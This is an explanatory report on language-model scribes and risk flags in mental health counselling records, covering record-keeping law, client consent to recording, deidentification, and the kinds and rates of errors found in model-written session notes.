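# Safety gates and human review for language models in mental health counselling records

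## Counselling records and what language models add to them

Counsellors, psychotherapists and psychologists write notes on most of their sessions, and these notes go into the client's record. Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now draft these notes from a recording of the session. They can also search the session for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts, and alert the counsellor or a supervisor. Services that buy these tools have to decide whether to allow model-written text in a client's record and, if so, who must check it first and how.

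### What a record is for, and who reads it

The American Psychological Association's *Record Keeping Guidelines* (2007), which the association set to expire after ten years, list several purposes for records. Records help psychologists provide good care and help colleagues who share the case. They let someone else take over if the psychologist falls ill or dies, or if the client moves on. Supervisors and trainers work from them, and insurers generally want them before they pay. They also show how a psychologist reached a decision, above all in high-risk situations, and help in answering a complaint. New York State's education department (NYSED) has a similar list for psychologists, which also includes refreshing the psychologist's own memory.

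People the client has never met may read a counselling record. According to Metanoia Institute's *Taking and storing notes and recordings*, a British guide for practitioners, clients have an automatic right to see their records, and ethics committees, courts, lawyers and coroners may also have legal access. The American Psychological Association asks psychologists to consider how derogatory or pathologizing language in a record may affect the client. It also warns that many statutes and rules of evidence prohibit altering or removing an entry once it exists. Mistakes are therefore much easier to fix in a draft than in a signed note.

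American law distinguishes a therapist's progress notes from "psychotherapy notes". Progress notes go into the medical record and cover such things as symptoms, treatment plan and progress. Psychotherapy notes are the therapist's private notes on the conversation itself. The federal definition, in eCFR's *§ 164.501 Definitions*, covers notes in which a mental health professional documents or analyses the contents of a counselling session, provided that they are kept separate from the rest of the medical record. It excludes session times, test results, medication, the type and frequency of treatment, and any summary of diagnosis, functional status, treatment plan, symptoms, prognosis or progress. According to *Psychotherapy vs Progress Notes* (2024), from the University of Washington's AIMS Center, the notes must be kept in a different place, and using coloured paper in the same chart does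 not count.

HHS, the federal health department, says the private notes get stronger protection because they are particularly sensitive and usually only their author needs them. Under HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, a therapist must get the client's authorisation before disclosing them, even to another clinician treating the same client. The few exceptions include mandatory reports of abuse and duties to warn of serious and imminent harm. The American Psychiatric Association's *Psychotherapy Notes under HIPAA* explains that a therapist's failure to produce the notes is not grounds for denying payment.

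A note drafted by a model will usually have less protection than psychotherapy notes, because the definition of psychotherapy notes excludes summaries of symptoms, treatment plan and progress. A stored transcript is harder to classify. It documents the conversation, as private notes do, but no therapist wrote it, and a software company may hold it.

British practice is looser. The British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP) tells clients that no law requires therapists to keep notes, although a member who faced a complaint would have to give reasons for having none. A therapist may log only the times and dates of sessions or write in depth. For a therapist who keeps only a log, a tool that drafts a full note after every session creates a detailed record that would not otherwise exist and saves no paperwork. The American Psychological Association noted that some clients want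 a minimal record to protect their privacy.

### One session, from audio to record

An ambient scribe is software that records a session, transcribes it and drafts the note. NPR's *Therapists are using AI to take notes* describes one called Berries. The therapist activates Berries and can later edit the draft, discard it or save it to a medical record.

Suppose a client spends fifty minutes talking about bad sleep, a quarrel with her brother and trouble at work, and mentions in passing that some mornings she would rather not wake up. The counsellor asks about it. The client says she has no plan to hurt herself, and they go back to talking about her brother.

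The software turns the audio into a transcript. The audio and transcript are the source, which anyone can use to check what the model writes afterwards, but they may not both be kept. Tal Salman, co-chief executive of the company behind Berries, told NPR that the company deletes audio immediately and stores the transcripts. If the software mishears the remark about not waking up as something harmless and the audio has been deleted, the counsellor's memory is the only remaining evidence of what was said.

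The model uses the transcript to write a draft summary, which no human has yet approved. The draft might say that the client reports poor sleep, conflict with a brother and stress at work. The same model or another may also raise a risk flag, a signal that the session may indicate a risk of suicide, self-harm, violence, abuse or addiction. The counsellor reviews both, sometimes with the help of an automated check, and signs the note, which then enters the record.

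Every sentence of that draft is true, but it omits the remark that a later reader most needs. The counsellor can find this omission by comparing the draft with the transcript. That comparison can't establish whether the flag is right. The flag is a claim about danger to the client, and the transcript shows only that she said something worrying and then denied having a plan, so someone has to assess her.

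A flag may also lead to a phone call or a crisis referral the same evening, whereas a summary sits in the file until somebody reads it. Yang and Ha (2026), in *A Human-Governed Clinical Informatics Framework for Safe AI-Assisted Mental Health Counseling*, describe how false alarms can bring unnecessary diagnostic labels and make staff tired of alerts, while missed cases can leave self-harm, violence or addiction unrecognised.

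### Counting right and wrong flags

A hypothetical service with 1,000 sessions a month can illustrate the standard measures. Suppose a careful assessor would find real risk in 50 of the sessions, and the model flags 40 of those 50 and 95 of the other 950.

- Sensitivity is the share of true risk cases that the model flags: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of cases without risk that the model leaves unflagged: 855 of 950, or 90%.
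- Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct: 40 of 135, or about 30%.
- Calibration is the match between a model's stated probabilities and what turns out to be true: of 100 sessions to which it gives a 20% chance of risk, about 20 should involve risk.

Positive predictive value is the figure staff will notice from day to day, and it depends heavily on how common risk is among clients. If the same model is used in a service where only 10 sessions in 1,000 involve risk, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged, it will flag 8 sessions correctly and 99 wrongly, so about 7% of its flags will be correct.

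Overall accuracy does not show any of this. The model at the first service classifies 895 of 1,000 sessions correctly, while a model that never flagged anybody would classify 950 correctly. Yang and Ha examined a released set of Korean models that predict depression, anxiety and addiction risk from counselling transcripts. The documentation reported accuracies of 67% to 74% but no sensitivity, specificity or calibration, so nobody can work out from it how many at-risk clients the models miss.

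### Who uses the tools, and why

Note-writing is among the most common uses of AI in mental health work, though only a minority of practitioners use AI for it. The National Register's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Psychological Practice* (2025) found that 56.9% of surveyed psychologists used AI for work in some way. Of 294 active users, 93 (31.6%) wrote session or progress notes with it, while 39.5% used it to answer work-related questions. Use is growing quickly. Michigan Public (2025) published a report in December that nearly a third of surveyed psychologists used AI tools monthly, more than double the share of the year before.

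The American Psychiatric Association has published two sets of figures on how psychiatrists use AI. Its *Survey of APA Members About AI Use in Practice* (2026) drew more than 2,000 responses from the United States and Canada in January and early February 2026. The most common use was clinical note-taking, at 26%, followed by administrative tasks, at 16%. The association's later infographic, *AI in Psychiatric Practice* (2026), gives 20% and 12% for the same uses. Both figures are about a quarter lower, which may only reflect a different base for the percentages. The share using AI for note-taking can therefore only be placed between about a fifth and a quarter.

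British evidence is more limited. *AI in Therapy* (2025), from the counselling and psychotherapy society NCPS, reports that many members use ChatGPT or the ambient scribe Heidi for administrative tasks, but that members answered with a firm no when the society asked whether AI had affected their practice. Some psychologists also use models to identify themes across records, according to *Exploring the Balance Between Innovation, Responsibility, and Human Judgment*, from ASPPB, the association of North American psychology licensing boards. An error in an old note could then pass into a new summary.

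Many of these users started using the tools without institutional support. ICT&health's *Half of psychotherapists use chatbots not built for therapy* covers a survey of clinicians in which 18% said that an employer or professional body had encouraged them to use AI, and 18.3% had received any formal training. Berries and its competitors generally charge between $19 and $99 a month, according to NPR, prices that appeal to practitioners who work alone.

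These practitioners want relief from paperwork. Kym Tolson, a therapist for 30 years, told NPR that most clinicians spend five to seven hours a week on documentation, and that her AI system has cut her own time from 15 or 20 minutes per client to about two. With 25 clients a week, that would save her between five and seven and a half hours. She is probably not typical. The National Register's users reported saving an average of 3.89 hours a week but a median of 2, so a few people with very large savings pull the average up, and these figures cover every use of AI, not just notes. NPR also cites an analysis of AI scribes at The Permanente Medical Group, a large American medical practice, where clinicians saved nearly 16,000 hours of documentation in a year, though they were medical clinicians rather than therapists.

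The other reason is that counsellors can pay more attention to the client when they are not writing, which Salman includes in his case for Berries. The Permanente clinicians reported better interactions with patients. It is less clear whether this benefit carries over to therapy, since some clients object to the recording itself.

Paperwork is a problem for helplines too, because a counsellor has to document each conversation, some of which last hours, amid hundreds of live calls a week. In *Designing Trustworthy AI for Helplines for Automated Data Entry*, the developer Tech Matters describes adding model-written summaries to Aselo, its open-source contact centre for helplines. Only helplines that opted in took part, and the team removed identifying details before any experiment. It first tried four summary formats, and the longer, more structured ones did better with both human raters and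 a language model used as a judge. The finished feature produces an editable three-paragraph summary with one click.

In the beta test, counsellors rated around 60% of the summaries and graded 81% of those "very accurate", which is about half of all the summaries produced. It is unknown whether counsellors tended to skip the good summaries or the bad ones. When they marked a summary "not accurate", the conversation had usually been too brief for three paragraphs to make sense. Counsellors often used the text largely unchanged, and the share of chats that needed less than 30 seconds of data entry afterwards rose, a small but statistically significant effect. Tech Matters interprets this as a gain in efficiency, which it is, but 30 seconds is also very little time to read three paragraphs and compare them with a long conversation.

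A second feature went less well. The team asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to sort conversations by issue, and at two of three helplines it beat a crude rule that always picked the three most common labels. Counsellors then explained that they had trouble remembering how overlapping labels differed. They said the long lists of categories (one helpline has 163) did not overwhelm them, since they mostly used a familiar few. Tech Matters paused the AI work on categories and went back to designing them with the helplines.

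### Four answers

Some clients and therapists want to keep language models out of both counselling records and sessions. Molly Quinn left a therapist who had recorded her with an AI tool without her agreement. "Tech companies shouldn't be in the room," she told NPR. The Independent reports that a British therapists' body has received complaints from other clients about AI note-taking. Marisa Cohen, a couples and sex therapist in New York, argues that clients may disclose less if they feel that something else is listening. Even perfect summaries would not resolve this objection. Cohen also worries that a hurried clinician may miss an error, which then becomes part of the record and, if the record is subpoenaed, can become part of someone's history.

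Vendors and many of their customers hold that the counsellor's signature is enough. Salman says that the clinician "remains fully responsible" for care and for the final documentation, much like a clinician who signs a note that an assistant typed. Tolson reviews every note before it enters the record, and she warns that the system sometimes invents things, so a clinician must "double- and triple-check". It is unclear how much of this checking fits into two minutes per client. If it does not fit, the signature makes the clinician answerable for errors but does little to prevent them.

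Yang and Ha want a governed workflow, a set process that fixes who checks model output, when it may enter the record and who answers for errors. A draft must go through a safety gate, which is a fixed set of checks, and then through human review, in which a qualified person documents a decision to approve, edit or reject it or to seek further assessment. A service would expand its use of the tools in stages as local evidence came in, and Yang and Ha do not recommend autonomous use at all. They acknowledge that their framework does not itself establish clinical safety or effectiveness. Following it would also use up some of the time the tools save, and a therapist in solo practice has no governance lead to sign anything off.

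Developers tend to plan for more automation as models improve. Tech Matters calls its two features the foundation for a "fully automated" data-entry assistant and plans to explore automated entry of form fields, though it also insists that counsellors should keep control over what goes into the record. The argument for more automation is that checking each draft takes the same time however good the drafts become, so at some point the checking is no longer worth the time. Whether this holds for counselling records depends on which errors disappear. A model could earn better ratings because it stopped padding its accounts of short chats, but still leave out the one sentence in which a client mentioned not wanting to wake up.

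## Recording sessions, client consent and confidentiality

Molly Quinn, a 31-year-old librarian in Fayetteville, Arkansas, had been seeing the same therapist for two years when the therapist mentioned trying an AI tool to take notes, NPR reported in May 2026. Quinn asked for time to research the tool because she wanted to know whether her words would stay on a local device or go to the cloud. Halfway through the session, she noticed that the therapist had stopped taking notes and had propped up an iPad. Quinn froze, then kept talking. "It felt like a violation," she told Johnston (2026) in *A growing number of therapists are using AI to record sessions*, the broadcast version of the story.

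Quinn cancelled her next appointment. The therapist offered to stop using the tool, but Quinn no longer trusted her. By January Quinn had found a new therapist and told them from the start that she did not want AI in her sessions. NPR gives only Quinn's side, and the first therapist may have taken a request for time as a yes. Still, the result would have been the same even if the software had worked perfectly, because the therapist started recording before answering Quinn's simple question about where the recording would go.

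### Where the words go

Before a service switches the tool on, it should be able to answer Quinn's question and several related ones: what the tool captures, where the company processes that data, how long the company keeps the audio and transcript, whether anyone trains models on them, and who can read them.

The company behind Berries, the scribe described earlier, says it keeps transcripts on servers in the United States, and its co-chief executive told NPR that it does not train its models on therapy content. Clients have no way to check either claim. Kellie Owens, who teaches medical ethics at New York University, told NPR that plenty of systems that comply fully with HIPAA have still had major data breaches.

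The online therapy company Talkspace describes its own tool, Smart Notes, more fully in *AI-Powered Documentation for Mental Health Providers* (2026). Smart Notes works from transcripts of video and audio sessions and from text messages between clients and therapists. Talkspace removes identifying details and sends the remaining text, with the treatment plan, to a Microsoft service that runs OpenAI's models. The service returns a draft and retains nothing, while Talkspace keeps the session data encrypted.

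The therapist and client must both consent before using Smart Notes. For research and product development, however, Talkspace relied on the privacy policy that users accepted when they opened their accounts. Owens says that people scroll through consent forms without reading them or feel pressured to agree. Few new clients can have understood from a privacy policy that their sessions might help develop a product.

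Deciding how long to keep the audio is harder. Deleting it at once, as Berries does, protects the client's privacy but destroys the best evidence of what she said. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* (Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in Dubai in which eight psychiatrists tried a scribe with four actors playing patients. One psychiatrist worried that a glitch would erase a recording when nobody had taken backup notes. A service could keep the audio until the counsellor signs the note, then delete it together with the transcript. The counsellor could then check the draft against the recording, and a thief would find a few days of sessions instead of several years. But nobody could go back to the recording if the client later complained about the note.

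### Taking the names out

Deidentification means removing details that identify the speaker. South Korea's AI Hub, whose counselling dataset Yang and Ha examined, did this for 1,661 sessions. The dataset's builders replaced identifying text with entity markers, so that a client's name became "@NAME". Other markers stood for addresses, phone numbers, dates of birth, email addresses, schools and hospitals. The builders also altered voices in the audio and covered identifying details with silence or beeps. Even so, the AI Hub released only the text.

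Names are easier to remove from a transcript than the other details that can identify a client. Suppose a transcript reads: "@NAME is a midwife at @HOSPITAL, moved here last year, and lost her twin brother in a climbing accident." If the town has 100 midwives and five of them arrived last year, it is very unlikely that two of the five lost a twin that way. Anyone who knows her will recognise her, and an hour of therapy contains dozens of such details. Software can find phone numbers because they look alike, but it has no standard pattern to search for with details like these.

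Removing the story as well would defeat the purpose, since a useful note has to record that the client is grieving for her brother. Deidentification therefore gives some protection if strangers obtain a large batch of transcripts, but very little if a colleague or an ex-husband obtains one. Yang and Ha removed the full text of transcripts and summaries before publishing their results, partly as a precaution and partly because the AI Hub's conditions of use restricted what they could share.

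### Asking, and asking again

Consent should cover specific uses of a session, because a client may want a model to draft the note but not to search the session for suicide risk or improve a vendor's product. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* found that 77 patients (74.8%) were comfortable with their physician using a scribe, but 61 (59.2%) did not want their data shared with its vendor. At least a third of the patients must have held both views, which a single yes-or-no question would not have shown, even though a commercial scribe usually works by sending the conversation to its vendor. Yang and Ha ask services to tell clients whenever model output influences the record, triage or messages to the client, and to explain that a qualified person still makes the decisions.

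A client also needs a real chance to refuse. If she first hears about the tool as the session begins, she has to decide in front of the person whose help she wants. Participants in *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, a focus group study, strongly preferred to hear about a scribe before the appointment, and one wanted to "know about it, think about it, review it" before deciding. Owens thinks a recording always calls for a spoken conversation, whatever the client has signed. Refusing should not leave the client worse off, so the counsellor must be willing to write her notes by hand.

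Clinicians do not reliably ask permission to record. In Dubai, only two of the eight psychiatrists indicated that they had done so. This may be because they knew their patients were actors, but they were also rehearsing how they would use the tool with real patients.

Some clients change their minds about recording partway through a session. Spring Health promises in *The real role of AI in mental health* that either the therapist or the client can opt out at any time. It is less clear what should happen to the part already recorded. If the service keeps it, the client has not fully withdrawn, and a model that drafts from it will produce an incomplete note. The simplest rule is to delete the recording and have the counsellor write the note. A primary care physician in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* said that patients usually ask to turn the scribe off when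 they are in a vulnerable, stressful situation. This physician usually avoids bringing up a new scribe in very sensitive appointments, and a counsellor who did the same would seldom use one.

Acute illness makes consent less certain. Bokhari and colleagues cite research in which roughly half of patients in hospital with acute schizophrenia had some impairment in their capacity to decide. Most counselling clients are much less ill, but capacity can change within a single session, so consent given at the start may no longer be valid once a client is in severe distress. Bokhari and colleagues ask whether clinicians should then pause the recording or seek consent again, and whether they should assess capacity to consent to AI documentation separately from capacity to consent to treatment. Both are hard to do with someone who has just begun to describe a suicide plan, which is also when a service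 would most want a risk flag to work. A counsellor in doubt can stop the recording and still assess the danger herself.

### What people think of it

NPR cites a YouGov survey in which about 11% of Americans were open to using AI for mental health care, 8% trusted it and nearly half were reluctant. Respondents may well have pictured a chatbot therapist, so the survey is weak evidence of attitudes to AI note-taking. In a vignette study by Sidney Shaw and Darin Bell, prospective patients rated therapy with disclosed AI use far below therapy with none, according to Psychiatric News' *For Psychotherapy Patients, No AI Is Better Than Any AI*. This is also weak evidence about note-taking, because the AI in the study helped therapists to communicate and did not transcribe anything.

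*What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in English social care. It surveyed 1,127 carers and analysed the answers of the 1,102 who passed an attention check. Each carer read one of three versions, chosen at random, of a story about Alex, who has mobility problems and becomes tearful while a social worker assesses what support Alex needs. In the first version, the social worker types notes. In the second, software records the conversation and drafts a summary, which the social worker checks and corrects. In the third, the social worker uses the summary without checking it. The carers rated the process on nine aspects of fairness. The table gives average ratings for five of these, on a scale with a midpoint of 3.

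| Aspect of fairness | Manual notes | Automated notes, reviewed | Automated notes, unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information for a fair decision | 3.66 | 3.69 | 2.86 |
| Transparency | 3.63 | 3.65 | 2.78 |
| Alex's control over the assessment | 3.36 | 3.14 | 2.37 |
| Treating Alex as a person | 3.85 | 3.49 | 2.76 |
| Privacy and confidentiality | 3.96 | 3.38 | 3.01 |

With human review, the automated notes did about as well as manual ones on six of the nine aspects. (The article gives the total as five but lists six.) They did worse on privacy, treating Alex as a person and collecting only the minimum necessary information. The privacy result makes sense, since the social worker reviews the summary after the software has recorded everything.

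However, the carers may have objected to a social worker taping a tearful person without permission, rather than to AI. None of the versions mentions anyone asking Alex's permission, and only the automated ones involve a recording. A version in which the social worker asked first would have separated these two objections. The carers were also judging a stranger's assessment, and only 10% had ever had one themselves. In their written comments, many of those who were broadly in favour wanted the person being assessed to see the summary and correct it. Counselling services could let clients do the same.

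### Whether recording changes what clients say

No published study appears to measure whether therapy clients disclose less when an ambient scribe is running. This is difficult to study partly because researchers comparing recorded with unrecorded sessions have transcripts of only the recorded ones. Researchers could switch the scribe on for a random half of consenting clients and ask all of them afterwards, in confidence, what they had held back.

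The available evidence is about clients' comfort with recording, and it is fairly reassuring. *Manifest Reactions of Patients and Interviewers to the Use of Sound Recording*, from 1956, found that 5 of 34 patients who allowed recording in psychiatric interviews were openly hostile to the idea. All five were also generally more hostile than average, so the recorder may not have been the cause. In *Comparing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Virtual Human*, a small trial of stress management for distressed women, most participants did not mind audio recording and four felt slightly more self-conscious. But clients can still leave things out when they feel comfortable, and such samples exclude anyone who refuses recording.

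Clinicians who use scribes are less sure. The physicians in the primary care study suspected that some patients reconsidered what to disclose even after agreeing to the recording, but they could only guess, since patients who withhold something don't usually say so.

### The case against recording at all

One argument against all recording in therapy is that it may inhibit clients, even if no data is ever breached. Clients tell therapists things they tell nobody else. If a recorder makes even a few of them hold back, those few are probably the ones with the most to hide, such as a suicide plan or a violent partner. No check of the draft can detect this loss, because what the client never said is missing from the source too. Consent doesn't solve the problem, since a client can agree to the recording and then censor herself.

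Promises to delete the recording may not help either. One of the primary care physicians told a patient he would delete it, and the patient still refused. The physician thought the patient simply didn't want anyone else forming an opinion of him. *Learning from tinnitus patients' narratives*, a psychodynamic case study, argues that a patient whose suffering other people cannot see has to be confident that the therapist is really listening, and may take a recording as a sign that the therapist has another project in mind.

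Defenders of scribes reply that therapists pay closer attention when they don't have to type. Tolson, the therapist whose time savings were described earlier, makes this case in NPR's reports, but she also consults for Berries. The Dubai simulation offers more detailed support. An actor playing a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept picking at a dress. The psychiatrists noticed at once when they used the scribe, but the actor "had to pick a lot more" when they were typing. With the scribe, one psychiatrist found time to ask about past trauma. Another thought their empathy was the same either way.

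The psychiatrists always used the scribe second, after they had practised and may have known the scenarios, so some of the improvement may not be due to the software. A bigger problem is that the patients were actors, who had no secrets of their own to protect. The simulation can therefore suggest that psychiatrists notice more with a scribe, but it can't test whether patients say less, as opponents of recording fear. The actor who played a patient with schizophrenia did say that, in that role, they might refuse consent.

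Recording can also change how the clinician behaves. One psychiatrist in Dubai began describing the patient's movements aloud ("I can see that you're fidgeting") so the software would capture them. In the 1956 study, 35% of the 40 therapists who answered a questionnaire said recording made them self-conscious about their technique and more careful in every interview.

The argument about attention also assumes that the therapist would otherwise be typing. Freud advised against taking notes during sessions because he thought the added precision did not justify the loss of attention. The therapist in the tinnitus study followed that advice, used no recorder, and wrote notes from memory after each session. A scribe would not make such a therapist more attentive, but it could preserve details she might forget and save her time afterwards. The time saved depends on how many mistakes she has to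 correct in the draft.

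## Errors in model-written session summaries

An ambient scribe produces a note in several steps, and an error in one step can be hard to see after the next. In *AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews*, Gülegen, Haaf and colleagues (2026) describe QUIXXS, a system they tried at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, turns the recording into text. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, summarises the transcript in segments of about five minutes. The software then joins the partial summaries and uses them to fill in a form. If Whisper gets a word wrong, the finished report may contain a fluent, plausible sentence built around that word.

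### Mishearing

Speech recognition software picks the words that best fit the sound and the surrounding text, so it tends to do badly with rare words such as drug names. In Berlin, "Zyprexa" became "Zuprexa" and "mirtazapine" became "metazapine". Most clinicians would spot these errors, but errors that make sense are harder to notice. One patient took a drug for high blood pressure, but the transcript listed "hypothermia" instead of "hypertension". Another patient correctly spelled "radio" backwards in a concentration test, but the transcript contained only three of the five letters, as if he had failed.

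*Transforming Cardiology with AI* gives a Dutch example in which the heart drug nebivolol became "patient rapporteert geen lol", or "patient reports no fun". A cardiologist would recognise the mistake, but in a counselling record it would look like loss of pleasure, one of the main symptoms of depression.

The usual measure of transcription accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. The Berlin interviews had an average rate of 9.44% and an average length of 2,684 words, so a typical transcript had about 250 errors. Most were probably harmless, but about a third of the errors were missing words, and even one missing word can do damage. If a client says "I'm not safe at home" and the transcript reads "I'm safe at home", a counsellor who relies on the draft might not ask about her partner again.

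The researchers also removed fillers such as "uhm" from both the software's transcript and the human one before comparing them. This is a reasonable way to test speech recognition, but a counsellor may care that a client hesitated before saying she was fine.

The software also has to work out who is speaking. Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025) tested six AI scribes on recordings of four simulated primary care visits (*Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*). Two of the scribes often failed to tell more than two speakers apart, and their notes attributed a third person's statements to the patient. In couples counselling, the same error could put one partner's drinking in the other partner's record. *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care* reports critical inaccuracies in 6 of 68 AI-written notes (8.8%) from an orthopaedic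 office. In five of the six, the software had included unrelated background words or fragments of conversation.

### What compression drops

A fifty-minute session produces thousands of words, but a note may have only a few hundred. The model tends to keep whatever looks like the usual content of a clinical note, so it may leave out indirect remarks. Suppose a client says early on that her sister would be good with the children, and half an hour later mentions that she has finally put her papers in order. Each remark alone sounds ordinary, but together they may mean that she is preparing to die. A system that summarises five minutes at a time can drop either remark before it has processed the other, and the later steps have only the partial summaries.

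Yang and Ha constructed a similar case to illustrate their framework. The client hints at hopelessness, being unable to go on and her family's burden, but the summary mentions only anxiety and disturbed sleep. A colleague who relied on this summary to take over the case might treat the client for insomnia.

Compression also replaces specific details with general ones. In the test by Ha and colleagues, some scribes shortened "Colles fracture", a type of broken wrist, to "fracture", and one version read "dog fracture". In a counselling note, "he held my wrists so I couldn't leave" might become "conflict with partner". The shorter phrase is true, but readers wouldn't know from it that the client had described violence.

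Scribes seem especially likely to omit personal history. All six scribes left something out, most often details about the history of the current illness, the patient's social history or lifestyle. One consistently omitted new social details directly relevant to the patient's problem. Engan, Landstad and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, asked 18 physicians and 13 psychologists at Norwegian rehabilitation centres to use a scribe called Noteless for about four weeks in early 2025. One participant complained that Noteless "filters out parts of the conversation about upbringing, conflicts, etc." Counselling sessions are often about these subjects, though they may be background in rehabilitation.

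In the Dubai simulation described earlier, clinicians liked that the scribe left out jokes and words of comfort, and Bokhari and colleagues considered this appropriate. Counsellors may disagree, because how a counsellor responded when the client began to cry can be the main thing that happened in the session, and a supervisor may want to read about it. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* reports that early users at two American health systems worried that formulaic notes could lose "soft data" such as emotion and uncertainty.

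### Filling in the template

Many AI scribes fill in a template with a heading for each topic. A language model can produce plausible text for any heading, whether or not the session covered it. If the template has a line for suicide risk and the counsellor never asked about suicide, the model may still write that the client denies suicidal thoughts, because notes very often say so under that heading. The next counsellor to read the note will then believe that someone asked the client about suicide.

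Errors of this kind have occurred in several trials. Three of the scribes that Ha and colleagues tested put information in the wrong section of the note, for example under "Objective", which is for findings such as physical examination results, when no examination had taken place. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, Memon, Brand and colleagues (2026) evaluated a 2024 trial in hospital outpatient clinics on Australia's Gold Coast, where staff reported notes containing medications, drug allergies, blood pressure readings, living arrangements and smoking status that nobody had discussed. One of the Norwegian clinicians also found a note listing medications that the patient had never mentioned.

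A psychiatrist in Dubai saw a note that described the patient's affect (the emotion a patient visibly shows) as "euphoric" when it was not. The scribe worked from audio alone, so it could only infer affect from the conversation. One of the actors was playing a manic episode, which is commonly described as "euphoric", but Bokhari and colleagues do not say whether the error came from that consultation. In a real record, this error could lead a later reader to suspect mania.

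Templates can also prevent errors. The Dubai scribe recorded that one psychiatrist had not assessed the patient's forensic history (any involvement with crime or the courts), and it marked other skipped topics "not done". A counsellor who saw "not done" beside suicide risk could phone the client or ask at the next session. A service should therefore check what its scribe writes under headings the session didn't cover.

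Models may add reasons, as well as facts, that are missing from the record. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study of simulated primary care records, includes an AI summary that attributed an increase in diabetes medication to "worsening control". According to the record, the dose went up because the patient had tolerated the lower one. In counselling, a client might stop seeing a friend who has moved away, and the summary might say that she withdrew socially because of low mood. The withdrawal and the low mood could both be real, which makes the invented link between them easy to miss.

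### Everyday speech in clinical terms

Another psychiatrist in Dubai asked a patient "could you hear any voices", and the note recorded that the patient "denied auditory hallucinations". The psychiatrist called this "a very good interpretation of the psychiatric terms". Clinicians make the same translation, which helps colleagues read a note quickly.

Bokhari and colleagues are more cautious about the phrase "denied auditory hallucinations", because it may imply that the clinician explicitly assessed the symptom. A patient who says no to a question about voices may still hear music or footsteps, and may have heard voices last week, but the phrase suggests that somebody asked about all of these. A client who reads her own record may also take "denied" to mean that the counsellor did not believe her.

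Translating a client's words into clinical terms is riskier when she is describing her own state. "I was up and down all week" might become "mood lability", and a later summary might turn that into "possible bipolar disorder". This wording is overdiagnostic because no clinician has made the diagnosis, and it could reach an insurer or a court. A doctor in the Gold Coast trial wrote that the technology "jumped to conclusions that were not my own". Of the staff who answered the survey, 16% reported bias in the notes. Memon and colleagues describe a tendency towards particular diagnoses and their typical features.

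### How often people find errors

The Berlin study provides the most direct evidence from psychiatry. It simulated six admission interviews in German, and the interviewers wrote reports as they would for a real patient. A psychiatrically trained rater checked these reports and the AI's against the audio, using a long list of yes-or-no items such as whether the patient used nicotine. A second rater repeated the checks, and the two mostly agreed.

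The human reports were right on 94% of items and the AI reports on 78%. As with risk flags, overall accuracy can make performance look better than it is because it counts every item a report correctly leaves out. The F1 score excludes those items. It combines precision, the share of reported items that were correct, with recall, the share of true items that were reported. The human reports scored 0.89 and the AI reports 0.55. A report would score 0.55 if 55% of its items were correct and it included 55% of the items it should have. The AI had particular trouble with psychopathology, the description of the patient's mental state, though it occasionally gave more context than the human did.

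Six interviews with people pretending to be ill are not enough to establish how large the gap is, and newer models may have narrowed it. At least one author is affiliated with the company that develops QUIXXS, though the company had little reason to want this result.

*Clinical Summaries of Social Media Timelines for Mental Health Monitoring* (Klein, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model summaries of 30 timelines, each a series of posts by one user of the peer-support platform TalkLife. Three graduate students in clinical psychology wrote the human summaries. They then rated each other's summaries and those from three set-ups of Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, without being told which was which. For factual consistency, the human summaries averaged 3.75 out of 5, the best model set-up 3.35 and the worst 3.08. For general usefulness, the two more elaborate set-ups did not score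 significantly lower than the human summaries.

Clinicians who read four of the timelines closely found a clearer difference between the human and model summaries. One person wanted closeness but had come to expect hurt, and reacted with anger at the other person, then with self-harm and despair. The human summary connected these steps, while the model described the relationship in generic terms. The models sometimes inferred diagnoses without support, but they also noticed things the students had missed, such as a user's aggressive way of communicating. The timelines contained posts rather than counselling sessions, and the students may have recognised each other's style. A 2024 benchmark by Adhikary and colleagues used counselling sessions, but the models it compared are several generations old, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

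The Norwegian study is closer to ordinary practice, since the patients were real and 13 of the 31 clinicians were psychologists. Researchers asked each clinician to rate one AI-written admission note. The average rating was 4.3 out of 5, and thoroughness scored lowest, at 3.9. These ratings may be generous, because a clinician who rates a note from memory can easily miss an omission if she has forgotten the same remark. One participant found that editing the drafts took longer than writing notes from scratch. *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* is a qualitative study of what goes wrong when a model rewrites psychiatrists' existing notes for patients.

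The larger studies come from general medicine. Bokhari and colleagues cite an evaluation of nearly 13,000 clinician-annotated sentences that found rates of about 1.5% for hallucinations and 3.5% for omissions. If hallucinations occurred independently at that rate, about 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one. The true share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in the same notes. *Beyond human ears*, a commentary on scribes, warns that reported rates also depend on definitions, since some studies count only factual inaccuracies as hallucinations while others include omissions.

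In the Gold Coast trial, 47% of the 43 staff who answered the survey had seen hallucinations, and a fifth of those staff said they were frequent. The 47% is a share of clinicians rather than notes, so a doctor who saw one invented allergy in a hundred consultations counts the same as one who saw many errors. Only two of the trial's 100 participants worked in mental health. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians rated 494 of their own AI-written notes, 86.6% of them favourably for accuracy and 82.5% favourably for thoroughness. They rated 12 notes (2.4%) as not accurate at all.

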